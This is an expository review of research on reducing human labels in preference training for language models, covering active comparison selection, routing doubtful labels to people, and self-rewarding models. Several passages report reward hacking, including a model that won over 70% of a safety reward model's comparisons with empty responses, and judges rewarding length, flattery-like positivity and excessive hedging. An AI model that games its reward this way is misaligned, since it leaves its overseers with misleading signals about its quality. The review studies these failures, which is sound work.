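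In the mathematics experiment, the trust function trained on one set of labelled problems and then selected answers to a harder set. For a teacher with 1.7 billion parameters, it selected 239 answers to the 335 easiest problems, and 80% of them were correct. It selected only 51 answers to the 1,847 hardest problems, and 10 of them were correct. Selecting fewer answers to the hard problems was appropriate, but about four in five of those it selected were still wrong. This matters because a chain meant to surpass people would have to rely on trust functions for the harder cases if people could label only the easier ones.

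## Language models at Google DeepMind, 2026: asking for the most informative comparisons

Each link of the chess chain needed new correct labels for its filter. If people had to supply them, the amount of labelling would depend heavily on how much a learner gained from each label. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested how many fewer comparisons a language model needs when it chooses them itself and learns from the answers immediately. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their model did as well as one trained on 200,000 comparisons gathered in advance. The experiment trained a single learner rather than a chain, and a larger model judged the comparisons in place of people.

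### One question out of 120

The learner was a nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma, a family of Google language models. It had learned from example answers but not yet from comparisons. For each prompt, it wrote 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs, and the judge compared the responses in only one pair.

The reward model starts as a copy of the same language model. A small network on top, called a head, turns the large network's internal representation of a response into a reward. One head supplies the rewards used in training, and another hundred only measure uncertainty. Each of the hundred adds the outputs of two small networks, one that keeps its random initial weights and one that trains on the judge's choices. The random networks make the heads disagree at first. Training brings their predictions together for responses similar to those already judged, but they continue to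 disagree about other responses. All the heads share the large network, so they add well under 5% to its parameters.

For every pair, each of the hundred heads predicts the probability that the judge will prefer the first response. The algorithm then sends the judge the pair whose predictions have the highest variance. The Atari experiment used the same kind of rule with little success, but it had only three predictors and about ten candidates for each question.

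In one example, the prompt is a request to classify a remark about drinking water as positive or negative. Before any training on choices, the predictions varied least for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most for the pair "positive" and "Neutral." A choice between the first pair would teach the learner almost nothing about what people want.

The algorithm selects one pair of responses for comparison for every prompt, even if the heads agree on all 120 pairs. Asghari and colleagues suggest that future work also select the prompts. The algorithm also can't select a response that the learner never generates. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding a bonus for unfamiliar kinds of response to the training objective, so that the learner generates more of them.

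### How the learner uses the answers

After every 64 choices, the reward model trains on them with the Bradley-Terry formula. The learner then trains on pairs of its own responses. Let p be the reward model's probability that one response beats the other. Training raises or lowers the probability of writing that response in proportion to:

signal = p − 1/2 + ε

Suppose p is 0.8. If ε is zero, the better response gets a signal of +0.3 and the worse one −0.3. If ε is 0.05, a value chosen here for illustration, the signals are +0.35 and −0.25. Asghari and colleagues call ε an "affirmative nudge". Without it, performance rose and then collapsed. A lower learning rate delayed the collapse, and going back to an earlier version of the model avoided it, but both gave worse results than the nudge.

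The paper does not explain why such a small nudge makes this difference. One possible reason is that making a poor response less likely makes other text more likely, including text worse than either response. The nudge strengthens updates that make the learner's responses more likely and weakens those that make them less likely. A separate penalty keeps the learner close to a moving average of its recent weights.

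For each of the 64 prompts, the learner trains on the pair of responses that the judge compared and on the pair with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. It then writes responses to another 64 prompts and, without consulting the judge, trains on two pairs for each, again with large differences in predicted reward. The judge therefore sees only about a quarter of the pairs used in each round. This is a form of the semi-supervised learning that Christiano's scheme requires.

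### Continual updating and choosing pairs

Asghari and colleagues compared four algorithms, which shows roughly where the saving comes from.

| Algorithm | When the learner updates | Which pair the judge compares |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | After all choices are in | Random responses from the original model |
| Periodic | Retrained after every 25,600 choices | Random responses from the latest model |
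| Online | After every 64 choices | Two of 16 responses, at random |
| Information-directed | After every 64 choices | The pair with the highest variance |

The offline algorithm has the same weakness as the Atari learners that got all their labels at the start, because its reward model learns only from the original model's responses. The periodic algorithm does not retrain until it has 25,600 choices, so at 20,000 it has no advantage over the offline algorithm, while the online algorithm has already updated more than 300 times.

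The online algorithm did much better than the offline one, but continual updating may not explain all of this difference. The online algorithm also uses the nudge and trains on pairs with large differences in predicted reward, whereas the offline algorithm trains on random pairs. Comparing the online and information-directed algorithms better isolates the effect of how pairs are chosen. These two also differ in the type of head, but the new type brought no improvement in the other algorithms.

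Choosing which pairs to compare brought a further clear improvement. Asghari and colleagues describe the gains from online learning and from selection as "enormous". The tenfold saving combines both gains because it compares the information-directed algorithm with the offline one, so it overstates what selection would save someone who already updates the model continually. Earlier methods of choosing comparisons for language models had reported twofold to fivefold savings, according to Asghari and colleagues' literature review.

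### The projected thousandfold saving

Asghari and colleagues also project that one million comparisons with their algorithm would match one billion with the offline algorithm. To get this figure, they fitted a curve to each algorithm's win rate, the average probability that the judge prefers the trained model's response to the original model's:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of comparisons, and a is the number at which the curve gives a win rate of 50%. The exponent b determines how quickly the share of losses falls as n grows. If b is 0.2, multiplying the number of comparisons by ten divides the share of losses by 1.6, for example from 30% to 19%.

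When one algorithm has a larger b than another, its advantage in labels grows without limit as the number of comparisons increases. A tenfold saving at 20,000 comparisons and a thousandfold saving at one million imply that the new algorithm's b is about 2.2 times the offline algorithm's. Increasing the new algorithm's comparisons 50-fold, from 20,000 to one million, therefore has the same effect as increasing the offline algorithm's about 5,000-fold, from 200,000 to one billion.

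The projection is very sensitive to this ratio. The saving at one million comparisons would be about 230-fold if b were 1.8 times as large, and about 3,500-fold if b were 2.5 times as large. The researchers had 200,000 training prompts, with one comparison each, so they extended the offline curve to 5,000 times as much data as they had.

The formula also assumes that both win rates approach 100%, which may not happen with real people. If people answered at random 10% of the time, as the Atari reward model assumed, no language model could win more than 95% of comparisons. The offline algorithm might also stop improving long before it reached that limit. Asghari and colleagues cite a study in which much more preference data brought hardly any improvement with current methods. In that case even a billion comparisons might not be enough to catch up, and the "thousandfold" figure would have no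 clear meaning. That figure depends on a curve that nobody has tested at this scale, whereas the tenfold saving was measured.

### Choices without people

The judge was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model than Gemma, and trained on real human feedback. It scored both responses and chose one at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula.

The simulated choices are therefore noisy, but the noise has exactly the form that the learner's reward model assumes. It is independent across comparisons, so it averages out, and the underlying preferences never change. Real people get tired, differ in taste, and may overlook the same error or favour the same confident style.

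Asghari and colleagues argue that the results are more likely to carry over to people because Gemini's choices are more complex than anything the smaller Gemma model does, as human choices may be too. This argument about complexity is reasonable, but it does not cover inconsistency, which was a problem for all of Zhou and Biyik's methods when real people answered. Selecting pairs on which the heads disagree could make this problem worse, because people may also find those pairs the hardest to compare.

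Updating after every 64 choices looks feasible with people. If 64 people worked at the same time and each comparison took five minutes, 20,000 comparisons would take about 26 hours. Developing the algorithm with people would be harder. The researchers developed all four algorithms by trial and error, using a simulator that could supply new choices whenever they needed them. With people, every trial would require more labels, which the final count of 20,000 would not include.

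The simulator also scored the finished models on 1,000 prompts that they had not trained on. Testing on new prompts shows whether a model has merely memorised its training examples, but not whether it has learned to exploit the simulator.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on the judgements of a reward model designed for safety. After 500 training steps, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the learner's win rate under the same reward model was above 70%. When asked what naphthalene does, another learner, trained with a weak judge, responded with a claim about an election.

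Gemini 1.5 Pro is probably much harder to exploit. The examples Asghari and colleagues print are coherent, and in one their model solves a mathematical problem that the offline model gets wrong. But a few examples cannot show how much of the measured improvement people would notice. It would have been a better test to have people, or at least an unrelated model, compare the finished models, and this would have needed far fewer labels than repeating the training with human labels.

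### When random pairs do as well

Oh and colleagues found almost no benefit from selecting comparisons rather than drawing them at random. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and updated the learner continually in both cases. Their four learners had about two to seven billion parameters, and the judges ranged from a weak reward model to GPT-5.

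Selecting pairs did not consistently improve win rates. When GPT-5 mini judged harmlessness, a small Qwen model won 85% of comparisons after training on random pairs and 66% after training on selected ones. Each round of selection and training also took 181 seconds, compared with 9 for random pairs. Selection did help in some unstable cases. With the weakest judge, the small Gemma model lost an average of 12 percentage points on general tests after training on random pairs, but only 0.4 points after training on selected ones. The three runs with random pairs differed very widely, which suggests that some collapsed and others did not.

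Oh and colleagues suggest that selection adds little after pretraining because a capable model's own responses are already informative. This can't be the whole explanation, since the DeepMind learner was larger than any of theirs and also had extensive pretraining. Part of the explanation is that their random baseline already updates continually, so their comparison leaves out the gain that the DeepMind learner got from continual updating.

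The selection rules also differ. Oh and colleagues first chose prompts for which the model's responses were hard to predict, and then pairs with a large difference in predicted reward. A request for a poem has many good responses, so its responses are hard to predict even if the model has learned people's preferences accurately. Without an ensemble, the rule can't distinguish this variety from uncertainty about preferences. A large difference in predicted reward also often means that the learner already expects people to prefer a particular response. The negative result is therefore evidence against only this rule, and the researchers list this as a limitation.

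An experiment by Ji and colleagues also suggests that selecting which pairs to label achieves little on its own. Their model requested labels for some pairs and trained on its own predictions for the rest. When they removed these predictions and kept only the selected labels, the average score fell from 59.01 to about 58.5, even though the algorithm used 38,000 to 43,000 labels instead of 32,000. Ordinary training had reached 58.60 with about 36,000 labels and no selection. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on the model's own predictions.

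Other results favour selection. In *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (2023), a selection method for DPO consistently beat random choice across several models and datasets, especially late in training. An oracle supplied the labels. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) proves that choosing prompts uniformly at random can waste labels. The proof shows that selection can help in some problems, but it doesn't establish how common those problems are.

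### Uncertain pairs or unequal pairs

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared many selection rules under the same conditions. Thirty language models wrote responses to each prompt, an ensemble estimated their rewards, and the rule being tested chose one pair of responses. A large language model scored the responses for qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness. The researchers used the resulting comparisons to train both an eight-billion-parameter language model, with DPO, and a reward model.

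The table shows the improvement over the untrained versions, which scored 0.506 on average across four benchmarks and 0.290 on a test of reward models. The researchers treat a difference as significant if it is at least 0.008 on the benchmark average or 0.02 on the reward model test.

| How the rule chooses a pair | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | +0.016 | +0.297 |
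| Two responses that may both be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| One response that may be the best, one that may be the worst | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible difference in reward | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| A large and a small Qwen model, no judge | +0.137 | +0.100 |

With either rule that selects for a large difference, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced a better language model than 60,000 random ones. The claim that one sixth of the labels is enough is based on this result. Reward models needed about 40,000 comparisons to match training on the full set, a much smaller reduction.

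The rule that selects the most uncertain comparison is closest to DeepMind's. It did worse than random selection for the language model, and its lead of 0.019 for the reward model was not quite statistically significant. Melikidze and colleagues explain that clear differences in quality give DPO a less noisy signal, while rules designed to find the best response often compare two strong ones.

I think DeepMind's rule could succeed where similar rules fail largely because it separates two jobs that DPO combines. DPO uses the same pair to learn about preferences and to train the language model. The DeepMind algorithm gets the judge's labels for uncertain pairs, which improve the reward model, and then trains the learner mostly on pairs with large differences in predicted reward, which need no label. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback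 via Bayesian Preference Inference*, also found it useful to combine two kinds of comparison. In a test on a mathematical function, their method needed the fewest comparisons when it gave equal weight to uncertain comparisons and to comparisons between strong candidates.

In the last row of the table, the response of a large Qwen model was always preferred to that of a small one. This required no labels and gave the best language model, so good results on such benchmarks don't prove that a model has learned much about anyone's preferences. The same pairs produced by far the worst reward model in the table, and the language model's advantage shrank sharply with two alternatives to DPO.

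### How many labels a good rule needs

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, derive bounds on the number of labels needed to predict the preferred response in every pair of a fixed set. Their argument is that the width of a confidence interval alone is a poor guide to what to ask. Suppose the estimated difference in reward is 2 for one pair, with a margin of error of 1.5, and 0.1 for another, with a margin of 0.4. The interval for the first pair is wider, but it lies entirely above zero, so the preferred response is already clear. The second interval runs from −0.3 to 0.5. Their simpler algorithm therefore asks about the pair with the largest value of:

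remaining uncertainty = margin of error − |estimated difference|

This gives −0.5 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second.

Suppose a label for one of d pairs gives no information about the others, and the true difference is 1 for every pair except one, where it is ε. A rule that always reduces the widest interval spreads labels almost evenly across the pairs and needs about d/ε² of them. Zhao and Jun's rule stops selecting the easy pairs and needs about d + 1/ε². For 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, this is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

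Their more complex algorithm has a guarantee for any such set of pairs. They also prove a lower bound that no reliable algorithm can beat. The main term of the guarantee matches this lower bound up to logarithmic factors and a constant that grows when some preferences are almost certain.

DeepMind's rule has some of the same advantage, because it measures the variance of predicted probabilities instead of rewards. If the heads' estimates of the difference in reward range from 4 to 6, their probabilities range only from 98.2% to 99.8%. If the estimates range from −0.5 to 0.5, the probabilities range from 38% to 62%, although the range of estimates is half as wide.

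Zhao and Jun prefer near-ties, while large differences work better in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, because the goals differ. Predicting every preference correctly requires settling the close cases, but improving a language model's responses mainly requires clear examples of better and worse ones. Close cases may matter more for an overseer in a chain, because a strong learner's best options will often be close in quality.

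The bounds assume that a linear formula with known features describes people's preferences exactly. Kääriäinen showed that the saving can disappear when the learner cannot represent the true rule. Zhao and Jun also tested the simpler algorithm on recorded human choices between chatbot responses, training only a linear head on a fixed language model. It predicted held-out choices better than five other methods, including random selection. This is better evidence about people than a simulation, but each recorded pair has only one fixed answer, so the test could not show how the algorithm performs when people contradict themselves or one another. Zhao and Jun did not train a language model on the resulting rewards, and they leave open how much a better reward model would improve one.

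## Sending people only the cases that a model judges badly

The selection rules tested on Gemma sent every question to the same judge. Another way to save human labels is to have a model label nearly everything and people label only what it would get wrong. In *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), Miranda and colleagues proposed learning which comparisons to send to people. Christiano's scheme needs a similar division of labour from the second learner onwards. The difficulty is finding the model's mistakes without having people check everything.

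### Labels that do not fit the pattern

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, find probable mistakes by training a reward model on another model's labels. GPT-4o first chose the better response in every pair of a dataset, and a smaller reward model learned to predict its choices. If GPT-4o is usually right, the reward model learns mostly from correct labels, so a wrong label tends to contradict what it has learned. For each pair, the researchers calculated:

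margin = predicted reward of GPT-4o's choice − predicted reward of the other response

They sorted the pairs by margin and looked for two points where the resulting curve bends sharply. Suppose the bends are at margins of 3 and 0.5. The system then handles the labels as follows:

- Above 3, it keeps GPT-4o's label.
- Between 0.5 and 3, it keeps some labels but leaves out those closest to 0.5.
- Between −3 and 0.5, people label a batch of pairs, starting from the lowest margins.
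- Below −3, it reverses GPT-4o's label without asking anyone, because the reward model contradicts the label so strongly.

A new reward model then trains on the labels that the system kept and on the human labels, each repeated four times. Its margins point to other doubtful labels, and the process repeats. In each round, people label 4% of a randomly chosen quarter of the dataset, or 1% of the whole. The last reward model labels all the pairs.

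The researchers used about 161,000 comparisons of chatbot responses and 93,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Human labels for 6% of the chatbot comparisons, roughly 9,700, raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. For the summaries, human labels for 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. When people labelled 6% of the comparisons, the gain per label was 15.9 times as large as with random selection for the chatbot responses and 5.3 times as large for the summaries.

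Xu and colleagues then trained a three-billion-parameter language model on each set of labels. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the trained model's responses to those of the same model before it was trained on comparisons.

| Source of the labels | Chatbot | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| All from GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| 6–7% human, chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| 6–7% human, chosen by margin | 58.1% | 62.3% |
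| All human, after corrections | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| All human, as originally recorded | 51.0% | 59.4% |

### Human labels corrected by a model

The last two rows differ because the researchers changed many of the human labels. The "human" answers in this experiment were choices already stored in the datasets. Because the datasets contain many mistakes, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the stored choices and reversed every choice that didn't match the model's prediction. This changed 25% of the choices about chatbot responses and 20% of those about summaries. They used the resulting labels as the correct answers in all their experiments.

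The reversals seem to have removed more mistakes than they added, since the language model improved. But they also made the human labels agree with a reward model on every pair. Another reward model can learn such labels much more easily than the choices of real people, who contradict themselves and one another. Before the reversals, labelling everything by hand was better than labelling with GPT-4o by only 1.8 points for the chatbot and 0.2 points for the summaries, so most of the apparent advantage of human judgement came from the reversals. Making them also required all of the human labels, so the experiment doesn't show that 6% would be enough for a dataset that nobody has labelled.

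The method can't find mistakes that follow a consistent pattern. If GPT-4o always preferred longer responses, the reward model would learn to prefer them too and give these labels large margins. As a safeguard, the system asks people about a sample of the labels with large margins. This sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or at most 161 chatbot comparisons. Even if people agreed with all of the sampled labels, the error rate among labels with large margins could still be almost 2%.

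### Finding mistakes behind confident answers

Two later systems look specifically for confident mistakes. In *CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), a model solves each problem eight times. If at least about half of its solutions reach the same answer, the model trains on that answer as if it were correct. Most of the other problems are candidates for a more reliable judge, which labels 300 problems per round, including some on which the model was consistent.

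To pick these, the system compares the model's internal representation of each problem with those of problems that the judge has confirmed the model solved correctly, and selects the ones that differ most. In the fourth round, 83% to 87% of the selected answers were wrong, depending on the dataset, compared with 70% to 74% when the researchers selected the least consistent answers from the same confident group. Internal representations can therefore also help identify where a model needs checking, although this method works only once the judge has confirmed some answers.

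After four rounds, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model solved 43.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. It solved 34.6% when the judge labelled random cases, 39.4% with the best other selection rule, and 36.4% without its own labels and the new problems it wrote for itself. With a stronger Qwen model, all the methods finished within 1.3 percentage points of one another on the same problems.

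*CoAct* also gives a bound on what the model's labels add. Let n be the number of correct labels from the judge, N the number of labels from the model, and e the model's error rate. Then:

shortfall with the judge's labels alone / shortfall with both ≥ √(1 + N(1 − 2e)²/n)

The shortfall is the distance from the best possible performance. With 300 correct labels and 2,700 model labels, the ratio is at least 2.6 if 10% of the model's labels are wrong and 1.6 if 30% are wrong. The proof assumes random errors. Consistent errors, which cause the most trouble in a chain, could make the mixture worse than the correct labels alone.

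The reliable judge was GPT-5, given the correct answers, although the paper describes the method as collaboration between people and AI. GPT-5 did about as well without the answers, which the researchers take as evidence that strong models can replace people. That may hold for mathematics and physics problems with objective answers, the only kind they tested.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, look for confident mistakes by consulting other models. A small model predicts which of two responses a particular person would prefer, and three larger models make the same prediction. Let p be the small model's probability that the person prefers the first response and m the average of the other three. The expected error of the small model is:

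expected error = m(1 − p)² + (1 − m)p²

If p is 0.9 and m is 0.4, the expected error is 0.49. If both are 0.5, it is 0.25. This rule sends the first case to the person, while a rule based only on the small model's uncertainty would send the second. If all four models wrongly predict 0.9, the expected error is only 0.09, so the person is unlikely to be asked.

A model may do well on average while misjudging a few people most of the time. Ding and colleagues therefore also give more weight to questions for people whose preferences the current labels represent poorly. They score how well the labels represent each person from 0 to 1, where 1 means no error. In one of their settings, the same improvement counts about 2.5 times as much for a person at 0.7 as for a person at 0.9. The method can also give extra weight to a chosen group.

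With this setting and correct labels for 20% of comparisons, the trained models recovered 75% to 86% of the gap between training on model labels alone and training on correct labels alone. Needing 20% is a smaller saving than needing 6%, but this task is harder because the people want different things. The people in these training experiments were invented profiles with synthetic preferences.

### Eight rounds with real annotators

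Skywork AI used real people and language models together to build a dataset for reward models (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *Skywork-Reward-V2*). Over eight rounds, they collected about a million labelled comparisons. The company then expanded the dataset to 26 million comparisons without further human labels, so people labelled fewer than 4% of them.

In each round, a reward model trained on the language models' labels and then predicted the human ones. For every human-labelled comparison, the system searched a large pool for similar cases. Let p be the probability that the reward model gave to the person's choice. The number of similar cases to retrieve was:

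- eight if p was 0.5 or less;
- 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p was higher.

A prediction of 0.6 for the person's choice led to four new cases, and a prediction of 0.9 led to one. Several language models labelled these cases, using the most similar human judgements as examples. The human labels therefore helped find the reward model's weaknesses and showed other models how to judge cases where it was weak. RLTHF instead sends the doubtful cases to people, so each human label corrects one case directly.

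Liu and colleagues compared ways of improving the data in the first round. Filtering new comparisons with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by only 0.1 points. Filtering them with human judgement raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model. When the language models were given similar human-labelled examples, the score was 0.9 points higher than without the examples.

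How people judged made an even larger difference. Starting from a score of 71.0, the researchers had the same annotators label three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions:

| What the annotators had | Reward model's score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what to look for | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and other tools | 74.2 |

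The three sets differed by up to 0.6 points before relabelling, so the gain of 0.4 points from unaided judgement may be due to chance. The gain with every kind of help was much larger, at 3.2 points. Annotators could ask a model to run code or help with mathematics, but they had to make the final decision themselves. This resembles the later form of Christiano's scheme, in which a person judges with the help of assistants. The results suggest that some of the effort spent on choosing questions would be better spent on helping people answer them.

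Language models also influenced the verdicts by writing the first version of the guidelines for each comparison, which annotators had to follow instead of stating what they liked. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the labels more consistent but may miss minority preferences. In the final expansion, the system kept an existing label without checking it further if the reward model agreed with it, so it didn't catch mistakes that the label and the reward model shared.

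### More model labels do not remove their bias

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) found the opposite in a study of hate speech on TikTok. Three of its four classifiers did better when trained on a language model's labels than on human labels, at a tenth of the cost. The saving depended on splitting the judgement into parts instead of asking for one overall verdict. The study also used newer models than Skywork AI, which could not afford to use the latest reasoning models on a large scale. Skywork AI's finding that language models alone barely help may therefore be out of date for some tasks. The hate speech study still used people's judgements as the standard for measuring the classifiers.

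Without such a standard, many model labels can outweigh the human ones. Suppose people choose a certain kind of response 60% of the time and a model chooses it 40% of the time. With 10,000 human labels and 90,000 model labels, the combined rate is 42%, and adding more model labels brings it closer to 40%. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the probability that people choose a response and the probability that the model does.

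A standard correction measures the difference on cases that both have labelled:

corrected average = model's average on all cases + average difference between people and the model

Asking people to label only the cases that a model probably got wrong finds mistakes efficiently but makes them look more common than they are. Suppose the model chooses a response in 40% of cases. If people choose it 20 points more often in a random sample, the corrected figure is 60%. If they label only the suspected mistakes, the difference might be 50 points, which would give a "corrected" figure of 90%. The system should also send people some random cases, or weight each label by the inverse of the probability that it was requested, as Beygelzimer and colleagues did.

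Ding and colleagues tested a correction based on this idea. It made little difference to how well the trained model predicted preferences on average, but it improved predictions for the people whose preferences the model had predicted worst.

Businesses already route work between models and people. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes an online retail system that decides whether a model should label a case immediately, label it after longer reasoning, or leave it to a person. The system treats the human verdict as correct, although people can disagree about subjective rules. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) sends uncertain cases to a stronger model instead. This saves human time, but it can only bring the reward model closer to the stronger model's judgement, including its biases. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) mentions a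 method that passes cases on when a judge has low confidence and aims to guarantee a chosen level of agreement with people.

### A model that grades its own training

In all of these systems, a person or another system checks the model's labels. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, removed the check and let a model train on its own verdicts. They trained Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on 3,200 instructions with answers written by people. They then added 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. The model had written these examples itself, but the researchers used only those whose scores ranked the answers as people had.

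The model then wrote four answers to each new question and scored each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. It trained on the answers with the highest and lowest average scores, using direct preference optimisation. The improved model repeated the process. The researchers measured how often each version agreed with people about which of two answers was better:

| Version of the model | Agreement with people |
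|---|---|
| Trained on instructions only | 65.1% |
| Also trained on scoring examples | 78.7% |
| After one round on its own verdicts | 80.4% |
| After two rounds on its own verdicts | 81.7% |

Agreement with people didn't fall, which is encouraging for a chain. But the scoring examples filtered by human rankings added 13.6 points, and two rounds of self-judging added only 3.0. The test also used answers written by people, whereas the model's training depends on how well it judges its own answers, which change from round to round. Its agreement with people could fall on its own answers while rising on a fixed set of human-written ones.

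GPT-4 preferred the second version's answers to the first's in 55.5% of cases and the first's in 11.7%, with ties in the rest. Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 instructions blind, and found that later versions had a larger advantage over the model trained only on instructions. The average answer became more than twice as long, and model judges tend to favour long answers, so some of the improvement in GPT-4's verdicts may reflect length. Scores on several standard tests of knowledge and reasoning fell slightly over the two rounds. The researchers did not test safety, and they expected the gains to level off.

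### Why a judge likes answers similar to its own

Model judges also tend to rate their own answers more highly, and Goel and colleagues found that they favour answers from similar models too. One likely reason is that a model writes and judges with the same knowledge. If it hasn't learned that a medicine is dangerous for some patients, it will leave the warning out of its own answer and won't mark down another answer that lacks it. It may also recognise its own style and have learned to associate it with good answers. In the RLTHF experiments, GPT models had supplied the original labels, so Claude was used for the final comparison to limit this bias.

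In self-rewarding training, the model wrote all four answers it judges, so a general preference for its own answers wouldn't affect which one it chooses. Adding half a point to every score, for example, would leave the order the same. But a preference for a feature that varies between the answers, such as length or confidence, does affect the choice. Each round then makes that feature more common, and the next version of the model judges answers that already have more of it.

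Training the judge as well as the writer might correct this. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a later method, Meta-Rewarding, that has the model assess its own assessments and specifically corrects for length. The method is meant to keep the judge improving, because a judge that stops improving eventually gives little useful feedback and becomes easier to exploit. But the same model still makes the assessments at every level, so a shared blind spot can remain.

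### Fresh human labels in each round

The most direct evidence about fresh human labels comes from a version of the RLTHF experiments run for five rounds with and without them. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, provided the initial labels. The table gives the reward model's accuracy on the corrected human choices.

| Round | Chatbot, no human labels | Chatbot, human labels | Summaries, no human labels | Summaries, human labels |
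|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 75.0% | 75.0% | 74.7% | 74.7% |
| 1 | 75.1% | 79.9% | 75.0% | 78.1% |
| 2 | 74.8% | 82.7% | 74.5% | 80.7% |
| 3 | 73.5% | 84.7% | 74.9% | 82.5% |
| 4 | 74.8% | 87.6% | 75.4% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 75.7% | 87.7% | 75.2% | 83.7% |

Without human labels, accuracy neither collapsed nor improved much. Human labels helped only when the system also removed doubtful model labels and repeated the human ones. When the researchers left out both steps, accuracy after five rounds was only 75.8% for the chatbot and 76.0% for the summaries, because there were too few human labels to outweigh the wrong model labels still in the training data. An overseer in a chain would therefore need to do more than occasionally add a human label to a large collection of its own labels.

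The decline is sharper in image generators. In *SAIL* (2026), a model that trained on its own preferences without human preference data got much worse in the second round. Its images became less varied and its judgements less accurate. Mixing human preference data back in kept training stable.

In other experiments, models improved without new human labels. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025), a model that judges answers about images trained on its own data for four rounds. Its scores on two benchmarks rose by an average of 10% in the first round and about 3% in each later round. Four rounds are too few to show whether such gains last.

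Keeping the judge fixed can also prevent a collapse. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) examined training on majority answers, the method that failed for Wang and colleagues. Training was much more stable, and performance was about as good, when the original model produced all the labels before training began.

ALBA's separate overseers give it some of this protection while each learner trains, but a learner's mistakes can still pass to the next generation.

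Such mistakes don't necessarily grow. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) gave a model a trait, then trained a series of models, each on text from its predecessor. In most cases the trait stayed about the same or faded. Where it grew, the effect usually disappeared with a different random seed, and strong growth tended to make the text incoherent. These results make runaway growth less likely when each model merely imitates the last.

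Rewards, however, can push every generation further in the same direction. The paper warns that a trait can easily grow if a company keeps updating a model on feedback that favours the trait. It recommends tracking undesirable traits that human graders tend to rate highly, such as exaggerated positivity and excessive hedging. New human labels wouldn't correct these traits, because the people giving the labels reward them.
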